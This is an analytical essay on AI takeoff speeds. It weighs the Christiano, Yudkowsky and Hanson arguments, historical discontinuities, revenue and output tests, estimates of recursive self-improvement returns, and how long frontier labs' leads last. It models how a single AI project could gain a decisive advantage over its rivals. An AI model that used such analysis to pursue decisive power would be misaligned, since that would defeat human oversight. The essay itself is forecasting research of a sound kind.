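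Davidson also suggests measuring takeoff by how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. By this measure, Christiano's illustrative sequence of doublings takes about 15 years when fitted with a smooth hyperbola. A switch from fifteen-year to one-month doublings, spread evenly over a decade as in the last row of the table, takes two and a half years. Hanson could therefore easily be describing a much quicker change than Christiano, although both views are called "slow".

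### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom treats the gap between rivals as fixed when he argues that a fast takeoff favours one leader. But if takeoff lasts one year instead of ten because everything happens ten times as fast, a two-year gap shrinks to about ten weeks and the leader gains no advantage from the faster takeoff. Christiano expects something closer to this second case, because the rival's researchers also have better AI.

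*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* takes a position between them. It argues that a faster takeoff would probably speed up the most advanced AI research more than the rest of the economy and society, which would favour the leader, but that the size of this effect is highly uncertain. That uncertainty seems justified, and it means Bostrom's table of historical gaps can't settle the matter even if the gaps are accurate.

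Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about the same thing, although both expect smooth progress. In a comment quoted on Issawiki, Kokotajlo argues that a project's rate of innovation should rise with the number of innovations it can use, so an intelligence explosion would quickly widen the leader's advantage. The hyperbola 16/(16 − *t*) shows how smooth growth could do this. If a rival follows the same curve one year behind, the leader is 1.1 times as capable in year 8, twice as capable in year 15 and three times as capable half a year later.

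On the same page, Rice reconstructs Christiano's probable answer. In this reconstruction, the runners-up will have AI almost as good as the leader's, so they can resist fairly effectively and will soon reach the leader's current level. The leader will have moved further ahead by then, but that matters only if the extra capability is enough to overcome rivals who are themselves very powerful. Rice thinks that even Christiano would expect one winner if somebody introduced an advanced self-improving AI into a world without other capable AI. The dispute is therefore about how strong the leader's rivals will be and how much of the leader's work they can copy.

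### Whether locality follows from continuity

Barnett and Sammy Martin discussed in 2020 whether the argument about locality is really a separate argument. Martin, posting as SDM (2020), in *Modelling continuous progress*, claimed that nearly everyone agrees progress will be very fast once AGI exists, and that the main disagreement is over whether it will be discontinuous. He modified Bostrom's growth equation to show the difference. It can be written as:

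d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *s* *f*(*I*) *I*) *I*, with *f*(*I*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*(*I* − *I*ₐ)))

Here *I* is the AI's intelligence, *c* is the constant effort from people, and *I*ₐ is the level that Martin identifies with AGI. The function *f* is the fraction of the AI's ability that it can use to improve itself. A very high *d* makes this fraction jump from 0 to 1 at AGI, as in Bostrom's version, while a lower *d* makes it rise gradually. The factor *s* sets how powerful self-improvement is overall, so Martin can vary speed without changing how suddenly self-improvement begins.

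When Martin scaled one set of results to an economy that currently doubles every 23 years, the gradual version produced doublings of nine years, four years and about one year. The sudden version produced two more 23-year doublings and then one of about a year. He calls the scaling "irresponsible" because nothing ties the model to the real economy. The gradual version passes Christiano's test in this example, but Martin found that a low *d* doesn't guarantee that. With *s* at 0.1, takeoff was much slower even when self-improvement began fairly abruptly.

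In a comment on *Modelling Continuous Progress*, Barnett said he had thought the main disagreement was about locality. Martin agreed that the two sides disagree about locality, but said this follows from their disagreement about abrupt change. If growth switches suddenly to a much faster mode, a lead of a few months can put one project ahead of everyone else. He added that a sudden start to self-improvement is sufficient but not necessary for one project to explode "out of nowhere", because continuous growth could have the same result if it was steep enough.

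Martin is right that a jump makes a single leader more likely, which helps explain why Yudkowsky scores high on both, but "sufficient" is too strong. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project says only that a jump makes concentration highly likely at first, because one developer will presumably make it first. That lead may not last if the developer publishes its method or somebody steals it. The project also says that high fixed costs could cause concentration without a jump, by keeping most competitors out from the start.

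Martin's account fits Hanson least well. Martin groups him with Christiano as expecting continuous progress, yet defines discontinuous progress as a switch to a new growth mode, which is what Hanson predicts. By that definition, Hanson expects a discontinuity but still expects the gains to be spread across the economy. His view on locality must therefore rest mainly on his belief that innovations are small and spread easily, rather than on continuity.

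Barnett is right that locality needs its own argument, and that Yudkowsky and Hanson mostly argued about it. It is less central to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who mainly disagree about what weaker AI will do to the world first. The two questions get confused partly because people often state them together. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration distributed more widely, so a reader who accepts one half of either description may feel committed to the other half.

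*Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly observes that people's assumptions about continuity in different dimensions, such as takeoff and generality, seem strongly correlated in practice, though they need not be in principle. This correlation is weak evidence that continuity in one dimension actually goes with continuity in another, since the same few authors influenced much of the discussion. Hanson combines a break in growth with widely shared gains, and Kokotajlo combines smooth progress with a single winner, so at least two of the eight views don't follow the usual pattern.

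## Evidence on whether AI's effects arrive gradually

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appeal to the history of technology, and each can name inventions that suit him. AI Impacts tried to replace the anecdotes with a count. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead of their trends. Its researchers went on to measure 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. These are the totals AI Impacts published:

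| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of past progress | 20 of 38 | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 15 of 38 | 39 |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 of 38 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
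|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
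| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), but that isn't the chance that AI will produce one. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so Grace treats the figure as an upper bound at best. A technology's reputation is also a poor guide to whether it involved a large jump. A commenter on the post *A prior for technological discontinuities* compared its list with AI Impacts' findings for eight technologies that both covered. The post lists all eight as plausible big jumps, one tentatively, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three.

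Some of the ten events depended on a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Grace estimates that in 1903, a Wright Flyer with enough range would have been only about six years ahead of the ocean liners. By 1919, when a plane had the range, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that continuous designs can have discontinuous effects. But anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, and Grace thinks the same was true of missiles.

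Another pattern supports Christiano's view. Trends in secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its main job had two jumps in total, neither large. If progress is smoother where people are trying hardest, AI's usefulness should rise fairly smoothly, since developers are paid for usefulness. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace leaves open the question of what effect effort has. The only two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, had no jump of even ten years, though neither trend measures general ability.

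Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sharply changed speed at some point, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace says the link between jumps and changes of pace was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

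### Whether world output has ever skipped a step

AI Impacts also applied Christiano's test for slow takeoff to the past. It checked whether each doubling of world output in *n* years came after a complete doubling in 4*n* years or less. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without an earlier doubling in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Farming began during the second of these periods.

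Even the industrial revolution was gradual. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander jokes that one can't find it on a chart of British GDP, which looks like a single smooth curve. A takeoff that is fast by Christiano's test would therefore have no precedents in the last 5,000 years and one or two before that.

The older exceptions are weak evidence either way, because when two estimates of output are a thousand years apart, nobody can tell whether output grew steadily between them or all in one century. AI Impacts also warned in a May 2020 note that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

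### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution is the only precedent that involves general intelligence. Christiano argues, as described earlier, that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproducing and not for being useful, so their uselessness reveals little about AI that people design to be useful. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies that humans are useful in fields their ancestors never practised. Natural selection trained human brains to chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other humans, but the same brains could also do the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build the first nuclear plant. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by relatively few genes, so he concludes that a small addition to a design can open up a huge number of fields at once.

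On this view, what evolution selected for matters little, because it might explain why the human design took so long to find but not why that design generalises so far. Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of setting aside the one known case because circumstances were different, then assuming a smooth curve that nobody has observed.

Christiano also argues from probability. Suppose that before learning about chimpanzees, someone gives a 50% chance to his story, in which intelligence improves smoothly when optimized directly but can leap when evolution is selecting for something else. The leap from chimpanzees to humans was then at least 50% likely even if nothing is special about intelligence, so observing it can at most double the odds that intelligence inherently improves in jumps. If the story's prior probability is only 10%, the odds can rise up to tenfold. Yudkowsky replies that theories built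 to explain away a few awkward facts often deserve a low prior. Their disagreement about the chimpanzees therefore depends partly on how plausible Christiano's story seemed beforehand.

A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* suggests that the ability evolution neglected may have been culture, which is very useful but gave an animal little immediate reproductive advantage. AI developers have every reason to look for such useful abilities, but they could still search for years and then find one suddenly.

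Another version of the argument compares evolution to AI training. Evolution built brains slowly, and the brains then learned far faster than evolution could change them. Some people expect training to create a similar fast learner inside an AI, causing a sudden leap in capability. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects this inference. One reason for doubt is that most of what an animal learns dies with it. Culture made a huge difference for humans by letting them build on what earlier generations had learned. Developers can already copy everything a trained model has learned, so AI may have no equivalent change still to come.

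The AI of 2021 already fit neither side's view well. Yudkowsky described the language model GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", less deep than a chimpanzee's but spread over many more tasks. He allowed that neural networks, which are usually trained by many small corrections, might take a more gradual route than evolution did. Language models have since become useful in many fields while remaining unreliable in others. Partly general AI is therefore possible and profitable, as Christiano expected, though this doesn't rule out a deeper design that would overtake it.

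### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023 Christiano proposed using the amount that general AI systems earn to learn about takeoff before world output starts to surge. On the slow view, these systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, while on the fast view they will earn less. Supporters of the fast view rarely say how much less, so Christiano assumed a range for them, from $10 million, which a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion. He spread the probability evenly over the six tenfold steps in that range.

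Each time revenue passes a level without a takeoff, the versions of the fast view that put takeoff below that level turn out to be wrong. The slow view predicted that revenue would get there, so it loses nothing. If yearly revenue is *R* dollars, the odds shift towards the slow view by a factor of 6/(13 − log₁₀ *R*):

| Yearly revenue | Share of the fast view's range ruled out | Shift in the odds towards slow |
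|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's guess for 2023) | One third | 1.5 times |
| $10 billion | Half | 2 times |
| $100 billion | Two thirds | 3 times |
| $135 billion (latest reports for OpenAI and Anthropic) | 69% | 3.2 times |
| $1 trillion | Five sixths | 6 times |
| $10 trillion | All | No limit |

Someone who began with even odds would now give the slow view about 76%. However, most of the $135 billion is unconfirmed. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about the figure. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) had a single source for Anthropic's revenue at the end of July. The firmest number is older and comes from OpenAI's finance chief, quoted in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). That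 figure alone gives a factor of 2.2.

These figures are run rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year, and they leave out every other company. But the test uses a logarithm, so errors in the total have less effect on the result. If the true total were half as large, the factor would still be 2.8.

Christiano thought cost might be a better measure than revenue, since AI companies may reinvest most of what their systems produce. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the four companies' planned capital spending. Counting all of it would raise the factor to 5.3, though some of the spending is unrelated to AI.

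### Whether the fast view predicts anything about revenue

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a fast takeoff and objected that Christiano had invented a prediction for him. Byrnes doesn't think language models are early versions of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much they will earn. He would forecast their revenue from what they can do and how large the markets are.

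He also thinks the early part of the test is too easy. The translation industry alone earns about $60 billion a year, and machines were already doing some low-quality translation in the 1990s, so everybody should have expected AI to pass $1 billion. Passing it is therefore no evidence for the much stronger claim that AI will earn tens of trillions before takeoff.

Christiano replied that predicting a fast takeoff means predicting that weaker AI won't transform the world first. If language models did transform it, that would be a slow takeoff, whether or not they counted as AGI. Byrnes must therefore expect their impact to stop growing at some level, and Christiano asked which. If Byrnes were certain it would stop between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, today's revenue would be no evidence against him, but he would have to explain why $1 trillion is possible and $10 trillion isn't. Christiano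 accepted that Byrnes could consistently predict a fast takeoff if he expected AGI too soon for weaker AI's impact to grow.

Both have a point, and the range one chooses makes a real difference:

| Range given to the fast view | Shift in the odds at $135 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion (Christiano's original) | 3.2 times |
| $10 million to $100 trillion (a ceiling he also offered) | 2.4 times |
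| $1 billion to $10 trillion (leaving out the part Byrnes finds obvious) | 2.1 times |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 1.7 times |

The evidence favours slow takeoff in every row, but only modestly. Reporting the 3.2 without the assumption behind it would be misleading.

Yudkowsky, unlike Byrnes, made a testable claim. In 2021 Christiano described a world in which investors put trillions of dollars into AI research and AI revenue was probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He soon softened this, allowing that a trillion dollars might go into AI research while the decisive system came from an odd side project. Spending has since moved much closer to the level Christiano described, but revenue is still well short of it.

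Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. OpenAI's total revenue, an imperfect substitute for Codex revenue because it covers all the company's products, more than tripled from an annualised $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025.

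Less than seven weeks after *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026), the Axios report gave a figure about $30 billion higher. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, OpenAI's revenue rose by three quarters in that time. At the previous year's pace, that growth would have taken between five and six months, so revenue got about four months ahead of its trend. This is remarkable for a business, but very small compared with the jumps in AI Impacts' collection.

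### Smooth on one measure and abrupt on another

Different tests of AI capability give very different impressions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It has kept roughly to that pace. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's newest model.

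The speed-up made the trend steeper without a sudden jump in the index. The earlier pace was about eight points a year. By September 2026, more than two years of faster progress had put the index only about two years ahead of where the old pace would have taken it. Anyone who updated their trend after the speed-up would measure almost no departure from it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve completely, give the opposite impression. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports a best AI score of 0.5% when the test came out that month. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a comparable score of 62.7% less than six months later, using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% that day with a different harness that used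 OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, so the extra 37 points came from the surrounding software.

Smooth improvement can produce a score like this. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 0.5% of such puzzles, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 60.5%. The error rate might have fallen steadily for years before the score jumped. Test designers also pick tasks that current AI fails, so scores on a new test tend to start near zero.

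AI Impacts' method doesn't help much here, because the test has almost no earlier results. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). Astra's score came about three months earlier than the average pace from March to July would predict. There is no earlier trend to compare with the first rise from 0.5%.

Grace suspects that jumps in narrow trends average out in broader ones, though she isn't sure. If so, the index and the puzzle test are compatible, and neither settles whether AI's effects on the world will be gradual. Settling that would require showing that a sudden gain on a test led to an equally sudden gain in what people could do with the model.

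World output has not surged. But $135 billion in revenue is only about 0.1% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, so even if all of it were new production, it would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky would expect normal growth at this level of revenue.

### How participants read the record

People who think the record supports Christiano point to how long AI has spent within the human range. In 2021 he predicted that AI would move slowly through this range on many tasks, and said Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that AI would pass through it quickly. Yudkowsky had once compared a village idiot with Einstein, placing the two close together on the scale of possible minds. In a 2025 thread, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris called this comparison the most obvious example of Yudkowsky being wrong about how AI would go. Another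 participant objected that the comparison was about how much room there is above human intelligence, not how quickly AI would cross the human range. Shlegeris agreed that he had misdescribed it. Yudkowsky then said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

That is a clear success for Christiano's side, but it concerns progress before takeoff. The participant who had objected also argued that takeoff, as Christiano defined it, hadn't started. Christiano had expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already made strange. If it came within a few years of 2025, the economy would still be fairly normal, and the takeoff would be what Christiano calls fast. Another participant thought takeoff had begun, but under conditions quite different from the ones people used to model, with AI that is fairly general and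 better than most people in some areas but still isn't AGI.

Kokotajlo used the same reasoning in a discussion of OpenAI's o3 model. Teortaxes, an online commentator, had written that the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Kokotajlo replied that recent progress made him more confident of a fast takeoff. He expected superintelligence within a few years, which would leave weaker AI too little time to spread through the economy and double it.

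If he is right about the date, the timing supports his view. Suppose world output starts its first one-year doubling in January 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must already have completed a doubling by the end of 2029. If it grows by 3% in 2026, it then has to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano himself has said that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

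Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says the smoothness of progress so far has mildly surprised him. But he doesn't think it bears much on the old debate, because people who expected a sudden change expected it once AI could do AI research and improve itself. He offered to bet at two to one that the main predictions in Christiano's 2018 post would turn out false, because AI was being scaled up much faster than it was producing economic value. He would be surprised if the world economy doubled at all before growth became much faster. Another commenter replied that they couldn't imagine a magical threshold between AI automating 99.99% of their work and automating all of it.

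The revenue figures that favour the slow view in Christiano's revenue test point towards a fast takeoff in his output test, which gives Habryka and Kokotajlo some support. In Christiano's simple model, takeoff fails the output test if AI output multiplies by much more than three a year. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.3-fold between 2024 and 2025. If AI output kept growing at that rate while everything else grew by 3% a year, the economy would expand 1.95-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, just short of the required doubling. If the $70 billion report is right, growth in 2026 has been closer to fivefold a year, which would clearly fail the test. However, revenue isn't the same as output, and growth usually slows as a business gets larger.

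### Observations that would separate the views

Some future observations would be much more informative than anything so far:

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| AI revenue passes $1 trillion and approaches $10 trillion while world growth is still ordinary | Christiano, and strongly against Yudkowsky's 2021 expectations |
| World output grows by 10% in a year, clearly because of AI | Christiano, as Yudkowsky has conceded |
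| AI's yearly growth falls below threefold while it is still a small part of the economy | A slow takeoff by the output test |
| A product goes from almost no value to $100 billion a year within months | Yudkowsky, since Christiano thinks a sudden takeover would have precedents like this |
| Language models stop at assisting skilled people, and a different design overtakes them within about two years | Byrnes |

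The last row comes from Byrnes's forecast. He expects language models mostly to assist skilled people, not replace them, because he thinks the models can't keep inventing and permanently learning new concepts without going wrong. He thinks someone will eventually build a system that can, and that superintelligence may follow within a couple of years of the method becoming widely known. He calls his argument for this crude and says he could be wrong.

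Christiano points out that the evidence is lopsided. If Alice thinks the world will end at noon and Bob thinks it will end at some random time before noon, every minute that passes without the end counts against Bob, and nothing can count in his favour until it happens. Supporters of a sudden takeoff are in Bob's position, so a long run of evidence against them would look much the same whether they were wrong or merely early. They could make their view easier to test by naming the level of AI revenue or ability at which they would abandon it, as Christiano asked Byrnes to do.

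## Evidence on research feedback and on how long leads last

World output is still on its old trend, so it can't show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Measurements of AI research are rough but more direct, and they suggest that AI helps researchers a good deal, but probably not yet enough to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips. If AI starts to help that much, whether one project increases its lead over the others will depend partly on how far ahead it is at the time.

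### Estimates of *r*

Davidson's estimates of *r*, the returns to software research, were slightly above 1, with a wide range. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate *r* at about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use Eth and Davidson's ratio of growth rates, but their measure of research effort includes computing power as well as staff.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They base the efficiency figure on a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from text. They base the effort figure on staff numbers at leading laboratories, which grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity, which grew about 3.3-fold.

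The usual threshold of *r* = 1 applies when AI does all the research. People still do much of it, so Cunningham and colleagues use a broader condition. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if:

*r* × *u* × *s* > 1

*s* is the number of points a model gains on Epoch's Capabilities Index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and *u* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point. Epoch's data on training compute suggest that *s* is about 6.5, if a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, *u* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

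The only estimate of *u* is very rough. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but meeting the condition would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

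The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, which researchers dispute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates by Ho, by Whitfill, by Gundlach and by their co-authors. The table keeps research effort tripling every year and shows what each estimate would imply:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Implied *r* | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
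|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho (2026), all of training | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, 9% a point would be enough, and AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. The index gives some reason to doubt the tenfold estimate. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that growth would raise the score by 16 to 18 points a year, fairly close to the observed rise. With a tenfold gain, the score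 would rise by 24 or 25. The tenfold estimate would fit only if the compute behind leading models had stopped growing, and there is little public data on that since 2024.

METR, a group that assesses risks from frontier AI and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). Its researchers say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A steady index doesn't rule one out either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be rapid without feedback that strong.

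### What AI adds to AI research

Most of the evidence on *u* comes from people judging their own productivity. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic. Counts of code give higher numbers. *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

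More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half reviewing it. If writing becomes eight times as fast and reviewing stays the same, they finish only about 1.8 times as much work.

Anthropic has also compared its models' judgment with that of human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is relevant to research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats separately from coding, but making one good decision is easier than running a research programme.

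In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure measures how much of the work Claude directs, which could grow a lot without making the whole laboratory much faster.

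OpenAI's figures mostly cover its spending on AI assistance. In July 2026 it said the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This suggests that researchers find the agents valuable, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its results. It also makes research effort grow faster, so the measured *r* will fall unless algorithms improve faster in response. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

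METR tested AI models working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000. At the human rate, $10,000 of labour would produce a speedup of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the test is better evidence about hard improvements than easy ones.

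Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If such robots can reach only the lower branches, a hundred of them will clear those branches quickly and then stop. Early results from similarly limited agents could therefore look like the start of an explosion when they are a one-off gain.

### Accelerations that run out

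Progress could speed up for a while and then slow down again. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing to zero, training still takes half as much computing as before, and further gains have to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose answers take few resources to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of resources to test.

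A shortage of hardware could also end an acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some advances may help only with more computing power. In the extreme case, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would keep finding better algorithms but eventually get no benefit from them. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips, and they might look for different methods if the supply stopped growing.

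An acceleration might also be confined to AI research and similar work, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. World output could then stay on trend while one laboratory's algorithms improved very rapidly. Christiano's output test would not detect that change, even though the change might greatly affect who holds power.

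### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch counts 17 changes of leader between that release and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. These figures track models rather than companies, though, and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one.

Counted by company, the lead has been far more stable than the seven-week figure suggests. Ten of the 13 models in Epoch's table of leading models since September 2024 came from OpenAI, and only five of the 12 changes at the top were from one company to another. OpenAI held first place for 596 of the 635 days between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, in unbroken runs of 200, 216 and 180 days.

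But a company can stay in first place for years while its rivals are only just behind. A better measure of a lead is how long another company takes to beat the leader's score. For the ten OpenAI models in the table, the median was 108 days, with a range from 42 to 216. The longest lead, held by OpenAI's o3, is partly a result of requiring a rival to beat the score, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after 84 days. Differences this small are well within the index's margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition and slightly behind in another.

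Rankings also depend on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from people who vote on models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI, which had 1,481. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. OpenAI ranked fourth by this measure while it ranked first on Epoch's index.

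Developers outside the leading group are further behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as caught up if the older closed model isn't significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the lag to six months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI reports that this gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had set five months earlier.

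### What public models hide

All these lags compare released models, but a laboratory does its research with its best model, released or not. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software bugs before any public release. The model isn't among the leaders in Epoch's table. Willison's best guess is that OpenAI's spending rose steeply in late July when staff got access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had it for weeks before the public did.

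If every company delays releasing its models by two months, the gaps between them stay the same. The comparison becomes misleading when one company waits much longer than the others, and readers can't detect this from public scores. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so the true gap is probably larger than four months. Secrecy about methods and computing power makes it hard to tell whether a rival has nearly caught up or has only done well on the same tests.

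### What a three-month lead is worth

If two projects double their capability every *T* months and one is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable. The same lead can be trivial or enormous:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 8 times | About 8,000 times |
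| 7 months | 1.5 times | 128 times | Over a billion times |

Smooth progress and short leads are therefore compatible with a local takeoff if feedback makes progress fast enough. To apply the formula today, one can measure capability in effective compute. A rise of 14 index points a year corresponds to effective compute doubling about every 3.9 months, so a developer with a three-month lead has 1.7 times the effective compute of its nearest rival.

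If effective compute doubled in less than six and a half weeks, a leader three months ahead of four rivals would have more than four times as much as each of them, and so more than all four combined. That is about 2.6 times today's pace. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast as today by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. At that pace, a leader three months ahead would have five times each rival's effective compute. But twice the effective compute may give much more or much less than twice the power to act, so a leader with more than its rivals combined might still be unable to defeat them.

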